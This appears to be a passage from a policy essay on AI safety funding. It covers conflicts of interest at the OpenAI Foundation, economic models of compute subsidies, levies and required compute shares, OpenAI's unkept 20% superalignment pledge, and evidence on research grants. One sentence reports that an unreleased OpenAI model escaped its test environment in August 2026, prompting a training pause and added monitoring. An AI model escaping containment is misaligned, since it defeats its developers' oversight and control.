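A donor's investments are a more direct concern. Macroscopic, for example, invests for profit in the same areas where it gives grants. If a foundation owned shares in an AI company, a report that damaged the company would also reduce the foundation's wealth. Coefficient gives away its stakes in the companies it backs, a practice meant to prevent this conflict.

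Recipients also benefit from more funding, through higher salaries, more staff and a more important organisation to run. BlueDot is building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people. People who distribute grants can also earn more when the field grows. Lightcone Commons normally adds fees of 5%, or up to $2.25 million on a $45 million round, although it charges large donors less. These people have a reason to say that the field needs more money, and they are often the people new donors ask for advice.

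High pay isn't necessarily rent, though. If a researcher could earn $600,000 at a developer and accepts $300,000 at a nonprofit, that salary may be needed to keep them there. The hope of a later job at a developer is a harder problem, because it can make researchers cautious even when the developer has given them nothing, and independent funding doesn't remove that incentive.

### The OpenAI Foundation

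Most of these concerns apply to the OpenAI Foundation. It is supposed to help the public cope with AI, yet almost all of its wealth depends on one AI company. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing for 2025. The foundation began that year with about $14 million and ended it, after OpenAI's restructuring, with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. That made it the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

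The stake is probably worth more now. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at that price, although sales of new shares may have reduced the foundation's percentage.

Even at the older valuation, the conflict of interest is large. If OpenAI delayed a risky model and its value fell by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on paper, more than it has approved in grants since the spring. But the foundation could justify the delay by its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It also has the power to act, because it still controls the company, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) notes. How it uses that control may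 affect safety more than any grant it makes.

Some of the people who run the OpenAI Foundation have close ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, the foundation's chair, became OpenAI's chair in 2023. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the AI resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI and was still working there when the foundation appointed him, according to Fortune (2026). However, the head of life sciences came from Coefficient Giving, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has joined the foundation's board.

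In an essay for the OpenAI Foundation, Zaremba explains resilience by comparing AI with fire and electricity, which people made safer with fire departments, building codes, insulated wires and independent testing laboratories. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but that the foundation now sees alignment as one part of a larger problem.

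There is a good case for this approach, since even a perfectly aligned model could help a criminal if it did what the criminal asked. Critics could reply that it prepares society for whatever AI companies build but does little to address whether they should build it. Building codes also work because builders have to obey them. A foundation can pay someone to write a safety standard, but its grants can't make OpenAI or anyone else follow it.

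The foundation has given little to safety in the past. Its 2024 grants totalled about $7.6 million. Observer names two for safety, $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, which together made up about a quarter of the total. In 2025, when the foundation became one of the richest charities in the world, nearly all its giving went to community organisations, so it appears to have given almost nothing to safety research that year.

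The OpenAI Foundation's giving rose sharply in 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from 4 December, says the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. If approvals count, that meets the $1 billion it promised in March. The sum is about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. Its wealth is tied up in OpenAI, which has not yet gone public, so it can't easily spend the rest, and the $25 billion it has promised depends on the company's continued success.

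The foundation has published much more about its other programmes than about AI resilience:

- OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) identifies all 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million to explore uses of AI.
- Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, give examples of the projects that will share more than $125 million for scientific datasets.
- A $250 million programme will study and ease AI's effects on jobs, according to The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*.
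- The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation have announced a $50 million partnership to help cities improve public services with the most advanced AI.

As of 1 November, the foundation still had not published a list of recipients for its AI resilience funding. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether the money goes to people willing to criticise OpenAI, or what conditions come with it.

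Some of the other programmes could also bring OpenAI new customers among the cities and nonprofits that learn to use AI. The community fund is harder to describe as advertising, because its recipients can choose any AI product or none. But a company with a large market share still gains when more people use AI.

### What defenders of such funding can say

A grant made for selfish reasons can still produce useful results. Mahajan and Trefethen make a public-good argument that some health datasets never get made because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. If the foundation pays for an open dataset and the data are sound, a scientist can use them to develop a drug whether or not the grant improved OpenAI's reputation. The same is true of a safety method that other researchers can test themselves, but less so of an assessment that depends on secret evidence, because readers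 have to trust the assessor.

A funder can also give up some of its influence. OpenAI said its gift to the Alignment Project would not affect which projects the UK's AI Security Institute chooses, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. It also said outside researchers should explore ideas that may not fit any one company's plans. In November, it promised $2 million for a research network on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the researchers will control their own conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. Such terms address the most obvious kinds of interference, but researchers can still worry about the next gift, and OpenAI's reputation still benefits.

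Refusing a developer's support may leave important work undone. This argument is weaker for money than for access to models. Other funders expected to give well over $1 billion in 2026, so a good team that turns down a $1 million grant from a developer has a reasonable chance of finding the money elsewhere. But no foundation can give a researcher access to OpenAI's unfinished models. Unless a law requires developers to provide access, the choice is often between restricted access and none. Restricted access seems better if the researcher can disclose the restrictions, as Apollo did.

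If a financial interest were enough to dismiss an argument, very few people could take part in this debate, because critics have funders too. Universities that employ critics of technology companies often take money from such companies. Journalists also receive outside support. The Associated Press story about the foundation that appeared in Fortune ended with a note that outside support helps pay for the agency's coverage of philanthropy.

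However, a critic with a small university grant has much less to lose than a foundation with $167 billion in one company. The capture argument can also become impossible to disprove if critics see a developer's refusal to fund them as suppression and its funding as an attempt to buy a good name. Critics can avoid this by saying in advance what would change their minds. One reasonable test is whether the OpenAI Foundation pays for work that could cost OpenAI money, such as an independent study of whether the company should delay a model, and lets the researchers publish their evidence.

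## The case that subsidies can raise the danger and that developers should pay

Even an honest funder who pays for sound research can leave the public less safe, because AI developers may change their plans in response. A company that gets cheaper compute may use it to build a more powerful model. If outsiders find a cheaper way to prevent some kind of accident, the company may spend less on preventing it. The alternative is to make developers pay for safety themselves, much as governments charge factories for pollution.

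*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a mathematical model of how developers might react to cheaper compute. In the model, several developers compete to produce a powerful and possibly dangerous AI system, and an outside party can change the price they pay for compute. That party could be a government, or a cloud company that gives discounts to only some developers.

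### A race between developers

Each developer buys some compute and divides it between two uses. Compute spent on performance makes its system more capable and improves its chance of coming first. Compute spent on safety makes the developer less likely to cause a disaster. If *y* is the compute it spends on performance, its level of performance, *p*, is

*p* = *B* *y*ᵝ

Here *B* is the developer's productivity, and β describes how quickly performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, a developer must quadruple its compute to double its performance. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because many experiments have found that neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, improve with compute roughly this way.

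If *x* is the compute the developer spends on safety, then

*s* = *A* *x*ᵅ *p*⁻ᶿ

where *s* is the odds that this developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 4 mean four chances of avoiding a disaster for every chance of causing one, which is a probability of 80%. *A* and α do the same job for safety that *B* and β do for performance. The evidence for this second formula is thinner. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that few people have studied how safety grows with compute, and they rely on results from some safety benchmarks.

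The last term, *p*⁻ᶿ, links the two formulas. It represents the *safety tax*, the extra cost or loss of performance from building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster, unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is 0, a more capable system is no harder to make safe. The exponent can be negative if only safe products work well enough to sell, as may be true of self-driving cars.

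A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total for all developers, so a developer with a performance of 3 has a 75% chance against a rival with a performance of 1. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the losers get nothing. If there is a disaster, the prize is cancelled and every developer loses *d*, no matter who caused it.

In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster. If two developers each have an 80% chance of avoiding one, the chance that both do is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster. In both versions, a developer that neglects safety to gain speed gets the full increase in its own chance of winning but shares the added risk with its rivals.

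### When compute gets cheaper

Suppose compute becomes so cheap that a developer multiplies both its safety compute and its performance compute by the same factor, *c*. Putting the first formula into the second gives

*s* = *A* *B*⁻ᶿ *x*ᵅ *y*⁻ᶿᵝ

The extra safety compute multiplies the odds by *c*ᵅ. The extra performance compute multiplies them by *c*⁻ᶿᵝ, which lowers them if θ is positive. Together they multiply the odds by *c* to the power α − θβ, so the odds improve if α is greater than θβ and get worse if it is smaller.

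If α, β and θ are all 0.5, the power is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2 to the power 0.25, or about 1.19. If θ is 1.5 instead, the power is −0.25 and doubling multiplies the odds by about 0.84. A developer that started with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster would have an 83% chance in the first case and a 77% chance in the second. The chance that two such developers both avoid a disaster would go from 64% to about 68% in the first case and 59% in the second.

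In the second case, both developers have doubled their spending on safety, but the danger has still grown. A funder who looked only at their safety compute would think the subsidy had worked.

This calculation assumes that developers keep dividing their compute in the same proportions. In practice they would divide it differently, and each developer's choice would depend on what it expected the others to do. Jensen and colleagues therefore looked for *Nash equilibria*, in which no developer could do better by changing its plan while the others kept theirs. They couldn't find a general algebraic solution, so they used a computer program that started with a guess at each developer's plan, found each developer's best response to the others, and repeated this until the plans stopped changing.

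The first of Jensen and colleagues' four claims is that, when developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if θ is smaller. The simple calculation gives the same threshold and follows from the formulas by algebra, but this claim about the equilibrium rests on a finite number of test cases, and they say it isn't a strict mathematical result.

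Jensen and colleagues also do not estimate θ for real AI systems. They mention a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues in which helpful and harmless language models improved in similar ways as they grew. That is weak evidence about the far more capable agents of 2026, so a funder can't use their model to determine whether cheaper compute would help or harm today.

### Subsidising one developer

The second claim is that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder likes, provided that the developers would lose something in a disaster. Once its rivals can hardly compete, the subsidised developer no longer has to put most of its effort into performance and can use its cheap compute for safety.

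A smaller subsidy can instead raise the danger. When the safety tax is not too low, the danger first rises as one developer's compute gets cheaper, and falls only after the price has dropped much further, so a funder who ran out of money halfway could leave the danger higher than before. The result also depends on the prize staying the same size. A developer that wanted more capable AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance even with no serious rival. The funder would also be helping one company dominate a dangerous technology, a drawback the model doesn't include.

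The third claim is about which developer to subsidise when one is better than its rival at turning compute into performance. If the safety tax is high, it is better to subsidise the stronger developer, because a larger lead relieves the pressure to cut corners, whereas helping the rival makes the race closer. If the safety tax is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but a larger gap can tempt the one behind to neglect it, so in the main version of the model it is better to help the weaker developer. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1. These results only compare one subsidy with the other, and in an example where the subsidy halved the price of compute, subsidising nobody was safest at the highest values of θ.

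The fourth claim matters most to donors who want to support a safety-conscious developer, which Jensen and colleagues define as one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and the rival thinks safety is far cheaper than the safety-conscious developer does, subsidising the safety-conscious developer is the better choice. If it is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival, subsidising it often lowers safety. And if any developer can cause a disaster, even a very large difference between them doesn't guarantee that the more safety-conscious one is the better choice.

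However, the rival reacts to the subsidy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster and its rival has an 80% chance, so the chance that both avoid one is 72%. A subsidy raises the careful developer's chance to 92%. The rival, now falling behind, moves compute from safety to performance, which reduces its own chance to 75%. The chance that both avoid a disaster falls to 69%, even though the subsidized developer has become safer.

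Jensen and colleagues also tried defining the careful developer as the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Under many settings, it was then better to subsidise the less careful developer. A lead would let that developer slow down and spend more on safety, while the careful one would not sacrifice as much safety to catch up. This result undermines the argument that funding the most careful developer must make everyone safer, but it doesn't justify funding reckless companies, because the better choice depends on numbers that no funder knows.

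### What the model leaves out

The model includes only developers. Many of the grants described earlier go to universities and nonprofits, which aren't trying to build the most powerful AI system, so cheap compute for an academic laboratory doesn't improve its chance of winning the race. The model therefore applies most directly to discounts, tax relief and investments for AI companies.

Outside research can still affect developers indirectly. Suppose a nonprofit publishes a method that raises *A* by 20% for everyone. If developers change nothing else, their odds of avoiding a disaster also rise by 20%. But if α is 0.5, a developer could use the method, cut its safety compute by about 31%, and have the same odds as before. If it then spent the savings on performance, and θ was positive, its odds would fall below their original level. A developer with a lot to lose from a disaster would probably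 keep some of the extra safety, so outside research can help, but less than its funder expects.

The model also assumes a fixed number of developers, but cheaper compute could bring new companies into the race, and a very large subsidy to one could drive others out. Jensen and colleagues leave both possibilities to future work. The model's developers also decide everything at once and buy only compute, while real companies compete over years and spend heavily on staff.

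Perhaps the model's most important omission is a contract that sets conditions on the subsidy. In the model, a subsidy lowers the price of compute, and the developer can use what it buys however it likes. A government could instead offer a discount that a developer would lose if it failed an independent safety test. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying such contracts, which might prevent much of the harm they describe, but only if the government could tell whether the developer had met the conditions.

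### Taxes, levies and required shares

A government could make developers pay for safety by taxing the chips used to train AI, or by charging each developer a levy based on its research budget and giving the money to outside researchers. It could also require developers to use a minimum share of their own compute for safety.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects several such proposals. The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips most used for AI, should fund safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research done in the open. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

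The sums could be large. A levy of just over 2% on the OpenAI and Anthropic spending described earlier would have matched the 2025 total in Manifund's table. A third of OpenAI's research and development budget alone would have been $6.4 billion, more than three times the table's 2026 total.

With a levy on developers, the public doesn't have to guess whether a company would have done the work anyway, as it does with a grant. A levy also leaves donors free to spend their money on other causes. Developers would pass some of the cost on to their customers, but this is reasonable if a product's price should reflect the danger of making it.

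Competition between countries is a more serious problem. Jensen and colleagues point out that a government may regulate too little because it wants its own companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. If only one country charged a levy, it would give an advantage to developers elsewhere, who might be less careful.

The race model also gives a reason not to tax all compute at the same rate. A tax raises the price of compute, so it has the opposite effect to a subsidy. If developers are identical and θ is below α/β, a compute tax makes a disaster more likely because developers can afford less safety work. Anyone who uses the model to argue against cheap compute has to assume that the safety tax is high. Spending the revenue from a compute tax on outside safety research might make up for the loss, but the model can't show whether it would.

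*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares punishments with rewards in a different model of a race. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and risks a disaster that would wipe out its own gains.

If careless teams move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

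- Above about 78%, teams tend to be careful without any outside pressure.
- Between about 33% and 78%, they would do better if everyone were careful, but competition leads them to be careless.
- Below about 33%, they do better on average by taking the risk, because the extra speed is worth more than the likely loss.

In the middle range, slowing down careless teams usually reduced carelessness at least as well as speeding up careful ones. Rewards worked better only when they were expensive and had a very large effect for their cost. In the lowest range, strong punishments also stopped teams from taking worthwhile risks, but rewards did not. Han and colleagues concluded that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. Punishments may work better when people know early that the danger is high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

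In the model, the teams punish and reward one another, for example by reporting a careless rival or sharing knowledge with a careful one, and they lose some of their own speed by doing so. Jensen and colleagues describe this as a comparison of government taxes and subsidies, but a government isn't in the race and would face different costs.

Han and colleagues also judge each outcome only by what the teams gain or lose. If a careless team's system shut down a hospital, the patients' losses would not count. Counting harm to bystanders would shrink the range of cases in which carelessness brings a net gain and punishing it does harm. Such harm is a large part of the reason for concern about AI safety, so the argument for choosing rewards under uncertainty is weaker than it appears.

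The two models' findings on subsidies conflict less than they seem to. Han and colleagues' rewards go only to teams that have just taken precautions, while Jensen and colleagues' subsidies go to developers whatever they do. Both results fit the idea that a government should make its help depend on safe behaviour it can check.

### Who should give up the compute

If a law required more compute for safety, the developer would have to take it from something else. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compared taking it from the compute used to serve customers with taking it from the compute used to make models more capable.

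Gan imagines a single developer over the 18 months from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts. At the start, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. A regulator wants to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator may not reduce the value customers get from the developer's services over the period by more than 11.5%, or delay any advance in capability by more than 12 months.

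Taking the compute from capability research rather than from customers delays more capable models, which gives safety researchers more time before each new danger arrives. Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research delays the end of the period by only about three days. In Gan's main scenario, this reduces the danger 25% more than taking the same amount from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the compute that the developer will no longer need for capability research once the period ends.

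The better source of compute for extra safety work depends on how much of the compute freed by capability research could serve customers. Gan's threshold is 63.5% of all compute. If customers would receive more than that afterwards, the compute for extra safety work should come from their share. If they would receive less, capability research should contribute too. Customers' share would rise to 95% if they could use everything that capability research frees, and stay at 45% if they could use none of it.

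| Rule in Gan's scenario | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, more safety early | 50% | over a third at first, later 5% | the rest | 51% |
| Capability research pays, freed compute unusable by customers | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

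The percentages in the last column follow from an assumed scenario. Gan took the 75% starting risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that safety research is quite effective, setting its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. If the starting risk is 25% instead, customer-funded safety work done mostly at the beginning reduces it to 14%. If the danger continues after the period ends, a rule with the same limit on lost services can leave the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

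The threshold also depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra service to customers diminishes. If it diminishes faster than Gan assumes, the threshold rises to 240%, which means that capability research should contribute no matter how much compute customers could use. If it diminishes more slowly, the threshold falls to 43%. A larger limit on lost services also shifts the burden towards capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more.

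Gan calculates that capability research should pay once it uses more than about 64% of compute. Using Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, Gan also calculates that at least 73% of the company's compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. This suggests that capability research should pay in practice, but the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

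The result on timing may be more useful to a legislator. Spending more on safety at the start lowered the risk from 57.7% to 51% without taking more from customers overall, because early discoveries protect against all later dangers. A law that sets a fixed percentage for every year would miss this gain. But the developer in Gan's model has no rival that reacts to the rule. Jensen and colleagues' model shows why this matters, since a rule that binds only one developer could help a less careful one win.

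### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Developers sometimes promise compute for safety research without a law requiring it. The best-known promise came in July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team to find ways of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. It also planned to share the results widely and help make other companies' models safe, so the work could have had a large public benefit.

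Less than a year later, the company disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20%. Managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. The team published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

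The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, publicly supported part of their account after resigning, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation found that the team received 1–2% of compute.

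The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the last year. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its supply grew tenfold, the promised compute would be 2% of the new total.

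The team's share also depended on office politics. Its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Several sources said the shortage then got worse because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for more compute, though another said the problem had existed from the beginning. A legal requirement would not have depended on one scientist's standing with management.

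Other voluntary commitments may still have value despite one broken promise. OpenAI's recent agreements with outside assessors give those assessors real access to unfinished models. But the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of Altman's September 2026 promise to match Anthropic's plan to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The White House Accord of the same month commits six companies to internal controls and outside audits, but Gan notes that it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

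OpenAI can find the compute when its own operations are at risk. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The similarity to the percentage in its 2023 pledge is a coincidence. The new compute is for monitoring OpenAI's own systems, while the pledge was for research that other developers could also have used.

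### Relabelling capability work as safety

A legal requirement would be harder to ignore than a pledge, but developers could meet it by relabeling work they already do as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and easier to sell. If a law required 20% of compute to go to "safety" without defining the term, OpenAI might try to meet much of the requirement with its existing monitoring.

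Suppose a developer spends 6 of every 100 units of research compute on safety, and a law raises the minimum to 20. The developer relabels 10 units of product work that it was going to do anyway and adds 4 units of new safety research. It then reports more than three times as much safety compute as before, but the true amount has risen only from 6 to 10. The law has increased safety research by much less than it appears to, and legislators may wrongly believe they have dealt with the problem.

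Regulators could check some parts of such a rule fairly easily. Gan cites research suggesting that regulators can detect and measure large amounts of compute, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Regulators would find it much harder to tell whether an experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable. Even Anthropic has only a rough estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute, based on employees' best efforts to label one week's work.

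Some honestly labeled safety work also makes models more capable. Gan tested 13 assumptions about how safety research might work. When safety work didn't advance capability, a fixed rule chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best comparable rule for a regulator who knew which assumption was correct. When safety work did advance capability, the gap grew to as much as 5.9 points if customers could use all the freed compute, mainly because safety work delayed progress less than the regulator had expected and the regulator could have demanded more of it. These figures assume that the regulator can see exactly how the developer uses its compute, so they don't include the effect of false labels.

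Legislators could reduce relabelling by counting only certain kinds of work, such as tests by independent assessors or methods that developers share with competitors. This would exclude some useful private research, but developers have commercial reasons to pay for much of that. Auditors could also compare accounts from before and after the law to see whether developers had merely renamed old projects.

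A levy on a developer's total compute avoids most of the problem, because the government only has to measure that figure. Independent funders could then choose the research. They would still have to judge which projects were really about safety, but unlike developers, they would have no product to sell. The law would also have to require developers to give outside researchers access to their newest models. Developers could pay part of the levy in computing time on their own machines, so that outside researchers could run larger experiments than most grants can cover.

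## Whether a grant adds research or pays for what would have happened anyway

Researchers who win grants usually publish more afterwards than applicants who lose, but this is weak evidence of what the grants achieved. Funders try to pick the strongest applicants, who would often have done well without a grant. If winners go on to write ten papers each and losers write six, the gap of four reflects both the effect of the money and the funder's skill at choosing. A very skilful funder could report a large gap even if every winner would have published just as much without the money.

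Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants can also understate how much research grants make possible. Many rejected applicants seek funding elsewhere. If most of them get it, both groups do their research and the gap between them nearly disappears, even though none of them could have done the work without a grant from somebody.

A lottery among applicants would deal with the first problem, but the people who run grant programmes are usually reluctant to experiment, as the economist Sabrina Howell notes in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her work for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Economists instead study programmes that rank their applicants. Suppose 100 people apply and the budget covers 20. The 1st applicant is probably much better than the 100th, but the 20th and 21st are nearly equal, and only the 20th gets the money. If applicants just above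 the cutoff do better than those just below it across hundreds of competitions, the grant is the likely reason.

This method, called a *regression discontinuity design*, works only if the people who rank the applicants can't move the funding cutoff, because otherwise they could move it to include a favourite. It also measures the effect only on applicants near the cutoff. That helps a funder decide whether to make a few more grants, but it doesn't show what the top-ranked applicant would have done without one.

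### Grants to scientists

In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied all applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, from 1980 to 2000. Reviewers score each application, and those on the right side of a cutoff usually win. Administrators sometimes depart from that order, so Jacob and Lefgren used only the difference in funding that came from which side of the cutoff an application fell on. They also made an ordinary comparison of winners and losers. Both methods showed that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

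If one more paper is a 7% increase, these scientists would have published about 14 papers without the grant, so they must have had other ways to pay for their work. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that researchers who lose an NIH grant turn to another funder. In that case, the 7% measures how much more researchers publish with an NIH grant than with their next best source of money. The effect of having funding rather than none may be far larger.

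Counting a scientist's own papers also misses some of a grant's effect, because the grant pays students and staff who may publish without the grant holder. These students and staff have less protection than the grant holder if the money stops. The Good Science Project points out that a laboratory with several grants can cover a temporary gap by moving money around. But if a laboratory has a single NIH grant and its renewal is delayed by 30 days or more, its graduate students and junior researchers become more likely to have no job anywhere later. A grant can therefore matter a great deal to the people in a laboratory even if its head would have kept publishing without it.

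When a foundation saves the work of a scientist whom NIH has rejected, it has less money for someone else, whose project may disappear. Comparing the scientists NIH funds with those it rejects would miss that loss, so the 7% could understate what medicine would lose if NIH cut its whole budget.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by studying areas of research instead of individuals. NIH committees judge applications by type of science, while separate institutes fund them by disease. Each institute mostly follows the committees' rankings, so two equally promising areas of research can receive different amounts because of quirks in the rules. The economists linked these differences to later patents by pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. An extra $10 million from NIH led to a net increase of 2.3 private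 patents.

The companies as a whole patented more when the government spent more, which is evidence against complete crowding out. It doesn't show how many of the patents led to a useful drug, and Azoulay and colleagues could give only a range of estimates for what the patents were worth to their owners. AI safety researchers produce few patents, so a similar study of their field would have to trace whether developers used the results.

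Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied the US economy as a whole, using large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War. In the December 2025 version, they estimate the return on government research outside defence at 140% to 210%. This is good evidence for public research in general, but it is an average over decades of very different programmes, so it doesn't show that any particular programme is worth funding.

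*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no difference in later articles, citations or advanced dissertations between Russian medical researchers who won a presidential grant and those who lost. Its brief review of other research found that estimates elsewhere vary considerably. At the high end, winners in one physics programme published an average of six more articles than rejected applicants. None of these studies was randomised, so some of the variation may reflect how well each funder picked its winners.

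### Grants to small companies

The evidence that grants add research is stronger for young companies. The US Small Business Innovation Research programme requires 11 federal agencies to spend part of their research budgets on small firms, and the government takes no shares in return. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) applied the funding-line method to the Department of Energy's part of the programme. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) extended this work with census data and covers more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013.

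On average, 11 firms entered each competition and 1.7 won. Officials ranked the firms with help from outside experts and sent the list to a separate office. As the method requires, the officials did not yet know how many would win when they ranked the firms.

Winners first received up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to test an idea. This small grant had large effects:

- The chance of later raising venture capital rose from 10% to 19%, according to an early draft, Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*.
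- Patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by about 250%.
- Firms had about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would have had otherwise.

Grant winners raised more private investment than losing applicants, so the grants did not simply replace it. Howell thinks this is because the money paid for prototypes that investors could examine. She thinks it unlikely that investors treated a government grant as a sign of quality. The effects were larger for younger firms and for those that had more trouble raising money.

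Firms that succeeded in the first stage could apply for up to $1 million more over two years. The second grant doubled their citation-weighted patents but had no statistically significant effect on employment, revenue or wages. On Howell's averages, the first grant produced roughly ten times as many citation-weighted patents per dollar as the second. Too few firms competed for the second grant to use the funding-line method, so she had to compare all winners with all losers, which probably makes the second grant look better than it was.

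The second grant also drew a weaker group of applicants. Almost 40% of first-stage winners didn't apply for it, and venture-backed firms were especially unlikely to apply. The rules required firms to keep to their original business strategy and excluded those that were majority-owned by investors. A funder with similar rules could mainly support projects that no one else wanted to fund.

Each earlier award also cut the effect of a new first-stage grant on patents by 20%, and seven firms had each applied more than 50 times. Among larger firms that won many awards, public money seems to have displaced private investment. This should worry a funder that keeps renewing grants to recipients with good track records, because a good record also makes it easier to raise money elsewhere.

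Howell couldn't see how firms spent the grants or which patents came out of them. Her results show how the grants affected the firms, and a patent may benefit its owner much more than the public. The studies also leave out the work of applying, which could take one or two employees two months full-time. If all 11 firms in an average competition did that much work, they would spend a total of 22 to 44 months of employee time to win fewer than two grants.

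Slides that Howell presented to the National Academies describe two earlier studies of the same programme. Lerner (1999) found that winners grew faster than similar firms, but only if they had no earlier awards and were in regions with a lot of venture capital. Wallsten (2000) compared 367 winners with 90 rejected firms and found that the grants crowded out private research spending. Neither study used a funding line, but *The causal effects of R&D grants* used one to study a European programme modelled on the American one. It found sizeable gains in innovation, investment, employment and later private funding, although the estimates for revenue were less certain. Howell's findings therefore don't seem to be peculiar to American energy companies.

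A rise in recorded investment isn't enough to show that a subsidy worked. Howell's NBER summary describes tax credits that most US states offer to people who invest in startups. The credits increased the number of such investments by about 18% but created no detectable new high-tech firms or jobs. One reason was that relatives and company insiders claimed the credit for investments they would have made anyway.

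### When the money goes into pay

Even a grant that displaces no other money may buy less research than its size suggests. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US wage data to show that government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay. The effect was particularly strong in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Training a physicist takes years, so when budgets grow, employers compete for the physicists already available. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Firms that get no government money also have to match the higher wages, so they can afford less research.

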